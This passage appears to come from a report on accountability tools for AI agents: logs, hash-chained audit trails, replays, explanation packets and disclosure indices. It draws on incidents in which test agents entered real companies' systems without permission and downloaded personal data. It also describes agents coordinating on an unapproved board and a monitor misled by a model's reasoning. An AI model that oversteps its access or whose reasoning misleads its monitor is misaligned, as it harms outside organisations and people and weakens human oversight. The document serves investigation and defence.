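Most rights to an explanation belong to someone an organisation has made a decision about, and nobody had made a decision about these companies. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and American credit law covers people who apply for credit. None of these provisions covers a company whose systems an agent entered by mistake.

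The people whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded are in a somewhat better position. Where the GDPR applies, a company that suffers a serious data breach must tell the people affected what kind of breach it was, its likely consequences and what the company is doing about them. Those people could also ask Anthropic for any data about them in its transcripts, if they knew Anthropic was involved. These rules let people learn what happened to their data, but they don't require anyone to explain why the intruder acted.

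A harmed company could sue, and a court might order Anthropic to hand over records. The most useful records would probably show who set up the test, who should have checked the connection, and what each firm had told the other. The harmed company could prove carelessness without knowing whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. A regulator deciding whether the model is safe to use elsewhere has more reason to care what the model believed.

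### Model cards and general behaviour

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A card gives a model's purpose, its test results overall and for different groups of people, and the uses its developers advise against. Developers of large language models now often publish longer documents called system cards.

A model card helps prospective users decide whether a model suits a task. Anthropic's earlier system cards described milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness seen in these incidents. They did not prepare readers for anything this severe, because Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

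It has since built such a test, a simulated exercise in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. A testing firm should know these figures before it connects one of the models to the internet. The security company could infer from them that the intrusion was probably not a fluke, but it would still need to know which of its records the model had opened.

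### A log record for one action

A log records events in the order they happen. For an agent, it needs enough detail about each action for a reader to compare what the agent received with what it did. This is an invented record for the step at which the airline's agent asked whether the passenger could change her ticket:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 |
| Run and step | Run 88214, step 4 |
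| Model and prompt version | Model of 3 November; customer service prompt 17 |
| Instruction | Move the flight home from Friday to Saturday |
| Data retrieved | Booking: outward basic, return flexible |
| Agent's note | Fare type: basic |
| Tool call | Check whether change is allowed; fare type "basic" |
| Result | Not permitted |
| Human approval | None |

The mistake appears in the middle of the table, where the agent's note does not match the retrieved data. If the airline logged only the tool call and its result, the log would look correct.

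*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for the full chain from source data to action and effect, and calls for an entry at every handoff between agents. Agents may also communicate in ways their operator did not plan for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. A log limited to official handoffs would omit the messages on such a board, so it is safer to record everything an agent writes to a shared location.

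It is hard to decide whether to show reviewers the agent's written reasoning, because such text can be unreliable. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the incident transcripts. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the research model's run, by contrast, the monitor probably would have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A reviewer could get the benefits of both approaches by judging the actions first and then reading the reasoning.

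This experiment tested whether a reviewer notices harm, which is easier than finding its cause. In tests by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, language models rarely found the step that caused a failure.

### Identity, authority and protection against alteration

An audit trail adds to a log by recording who acted, on whose behalf and with what permission, and it protects the records so that others can rely on them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists poor audit trails among the ways agents fail, along with cases where nobody can work out who is responsible for the harm.

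The central question in the Opus 4.7 incident was whether the model had permission to access the company's system. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points to ask the model this, and it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it extended to a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The test instructions had not listed which systems the exercise covered. An audit trail that required a named source of permission for every new target would have had an empty field before the attack began.

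To protect the records against later changes, an organisation can link them in a hash chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th record and h(i) is its hash, a short string that the function H computes from the record and the previous hash. A toy version uses numbers. It starts from h(0) = 0, multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new record and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose someone later changes the second record from 7 to 8:

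| | Original record | Hash | Altered record | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 8 | 31 |
| 3 | 30 | 39 | 30 | 49 |

If a regulator received the final hash, 39, on the day of the run, it can recompute the chain, get 49 and see that the records have changed. In the toy version, a forger could hide the change by also altering the third record to 20, which brings the final hash back to 39. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find such a compensating change.

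The chain proves only that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the records since the organisation handed over the final hash. An organisation that keeps all the hashes to itself can rewrite the records and compute a new chain. The chain also does not prove that a record was true or complete when the system wrote it. If the airline's software logged the wrong fare, that record would still pass verification.

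Hash chains make tampering detectable, but they would not have helped Anthropic find the fourth incident sooner. The transcript existed, and the first search missed it for reasons other than tampering.

### Replaying a run

A log can show what an agent did, but not whether it would usually do the same. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model, the research model, had recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic later restarted that model from the same point and let it take up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

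Changing the transcript helped show why the model had stopped. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. The outcome therefore depended partly on the real company's name, as the July account suggested, and partly on luck.

How much luck depends on something the replays did not settle. If each further stretch of ten actions brought a new and independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

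1 − 0.945<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.68

If a run that fails to stop once is also likely to fail later, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Replay can fail because a model version has been retired or a website has changed. In these incidents, investigators could not repeat an attack on a real company, so Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the outside systems' responses in its longer replays, even though the purpose was to learn how the agent behaves with real systems. Restarting the agent partway through an incident also leaves its earlier misconduct in its context, which may make it more likely to continue.

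### A packet of evidence

Chaduvula and colleagues propose combining these materials in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains an explanation that a person can read, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how far to trust it. For an airline agent, the explanation might link each step of reasoning to the action that followed. The evidence would include the passenger's request, tool calls and changes to the agent's notes. The signals might come from replays or from checks for inconsistencies in the notes.

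For the research model, a packet might begin with the sentence "The agent stopped after recognising a real company". It would then include the relevant part of the transcript and report that the model stopped in 5.5 per cent of replays, and in none when the name was fictional. Few readers who saw the replay results would conclude that the model can be trusted to stop.

The trust signals are the packet's best feature, because logs and letters usually lack them. But a provider could easily weaken them by including only the checks its explanation passed, or by relying on a language model to grade the transcript. Chaduvula and colleagues' experiments compare the kinds of evidence a packet might contain, but don't test how well people use one. Until someone does, a packet is best treated as a checklist for investigators.

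### Fixed rules for the final decision

Another option is to give the agent less to decide. A language model can read documents and collect facts, while ordinary software applies a fixed, published rule to those facts. If the lender's software applied the 40 per cent repayment rule, the rule would be both the justification for a refusal and its immediate cause. The applicant could then check the figures, and a regulator could check the rule.

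The facts may still be wrong, as the passenger's fare type was. Fixed rules also suit some tasks better than others. Nobody can write down in advance every acceptable way to answer a complaint, but an airline can list the refunds that need an employee's approval.

In a hacking test, software could check each address the agent tries to reach against a list of permitted machines and block any that are not on it. Putting the same rule in the prompt works less well. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule in software does not weaken as the agent takes more turns, but somebody has to confirm that it works. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and Anthropic believes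 that none of these incidents would have occurred if they had been.

### How much developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents they studied, as of the end of 2025. They found none for 135 of the 240 combinations of agent and topic.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
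| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying language model is a poor substitute because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Ten agents showed users detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summaries of the reasoning without detailed tool traces.

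The figures cover only public information, so a business customer may see more. They also measure disclosure rather than safety. Claude Code, the only agent with information on all eight topics, is made by Anthropic, whose models entered other organisations' systems a few months later.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the companies assessed, but some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

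Companies disclosed least about their models' training data, computing power, use and effects. An affected person can do without the first two, but a regulator needs to know where a model is used before it can look for harm. Neither index measures whether anyone can explain a particular decision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability do not exist.

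### What detailed records cost

In the transcripts, Opus 4.7 downloaded other people's data, so a complete record of its actions may contain that data too. An organisation can reduce this privacy risk by storing sensitive content apart from the main log, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. Deleting a record would normally break a hash chain, but if the content is stored separately and the chain contains only a hash of it combined with a secret random number, the organisation can delete both the content and the number and leave the chain intact. If the hash covered only the content, someone could guess a name or fare and check whether its hash matched.

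Deleting records early can make an incident harder to investigate or a decision harder to explain. Anthropic found the January incident in August, more than six months later, so a company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum might have lost the evidence. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system for Anthropic's business customers that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Monitoring may catch an attack as it happens, but a lender that wants to explain a loan refusal two months later will have to keep its own record of what the model received and wrote.

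The volume of records is also a problem. The first stage of Anthropic's largest search reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. Reading those at one minute each would occupy about 90 people full-time for a year, and some of the runs contained well over a thousand actions. Anthropic used Claude to review them instead. Automated review is unavoidable at this scale, but an agent's reasoning can mislead it, so people should read at least a random sample of the transcripts it clears.

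A full transcript of an intrusion may expose a victim's weaknesses or help others repeat the attack. This is a good reason to keep the transcript from the public, but not from an independent investigator bound by confidentiality. The harmed company should at least receive the part about its own systems.

Each tool serves some audiences better than others:

| Tool | Affected person or harmed company | Regulator or outside investigator | Provider or deployer |
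|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Little help with a single case | What the provider tested and knew in advance | Whether the model suits the task |
| Log | Wrong facts, or what happened to their data | The course of one case, and patterns across many | The step to repair |
| Audit trail with hash chain | Whom to hold responsible | Who gave permission, and whether anyone changed the records | Proof of its own conduct, and gaps in its permissions |
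| Replay | Whether correcting an error changes the result | A test of the provider's explanation, given access to the model | A test of the suspected cause |
| Minimal Explanation Packet | Useful only with a short, plain summary | Claims and evidence together, ready to check | A checklist for investigations |
| Fixed final rule | An exact reason, if the facts are right | A rule to compare with the law | Fewer choices to explain, but less flexibility |
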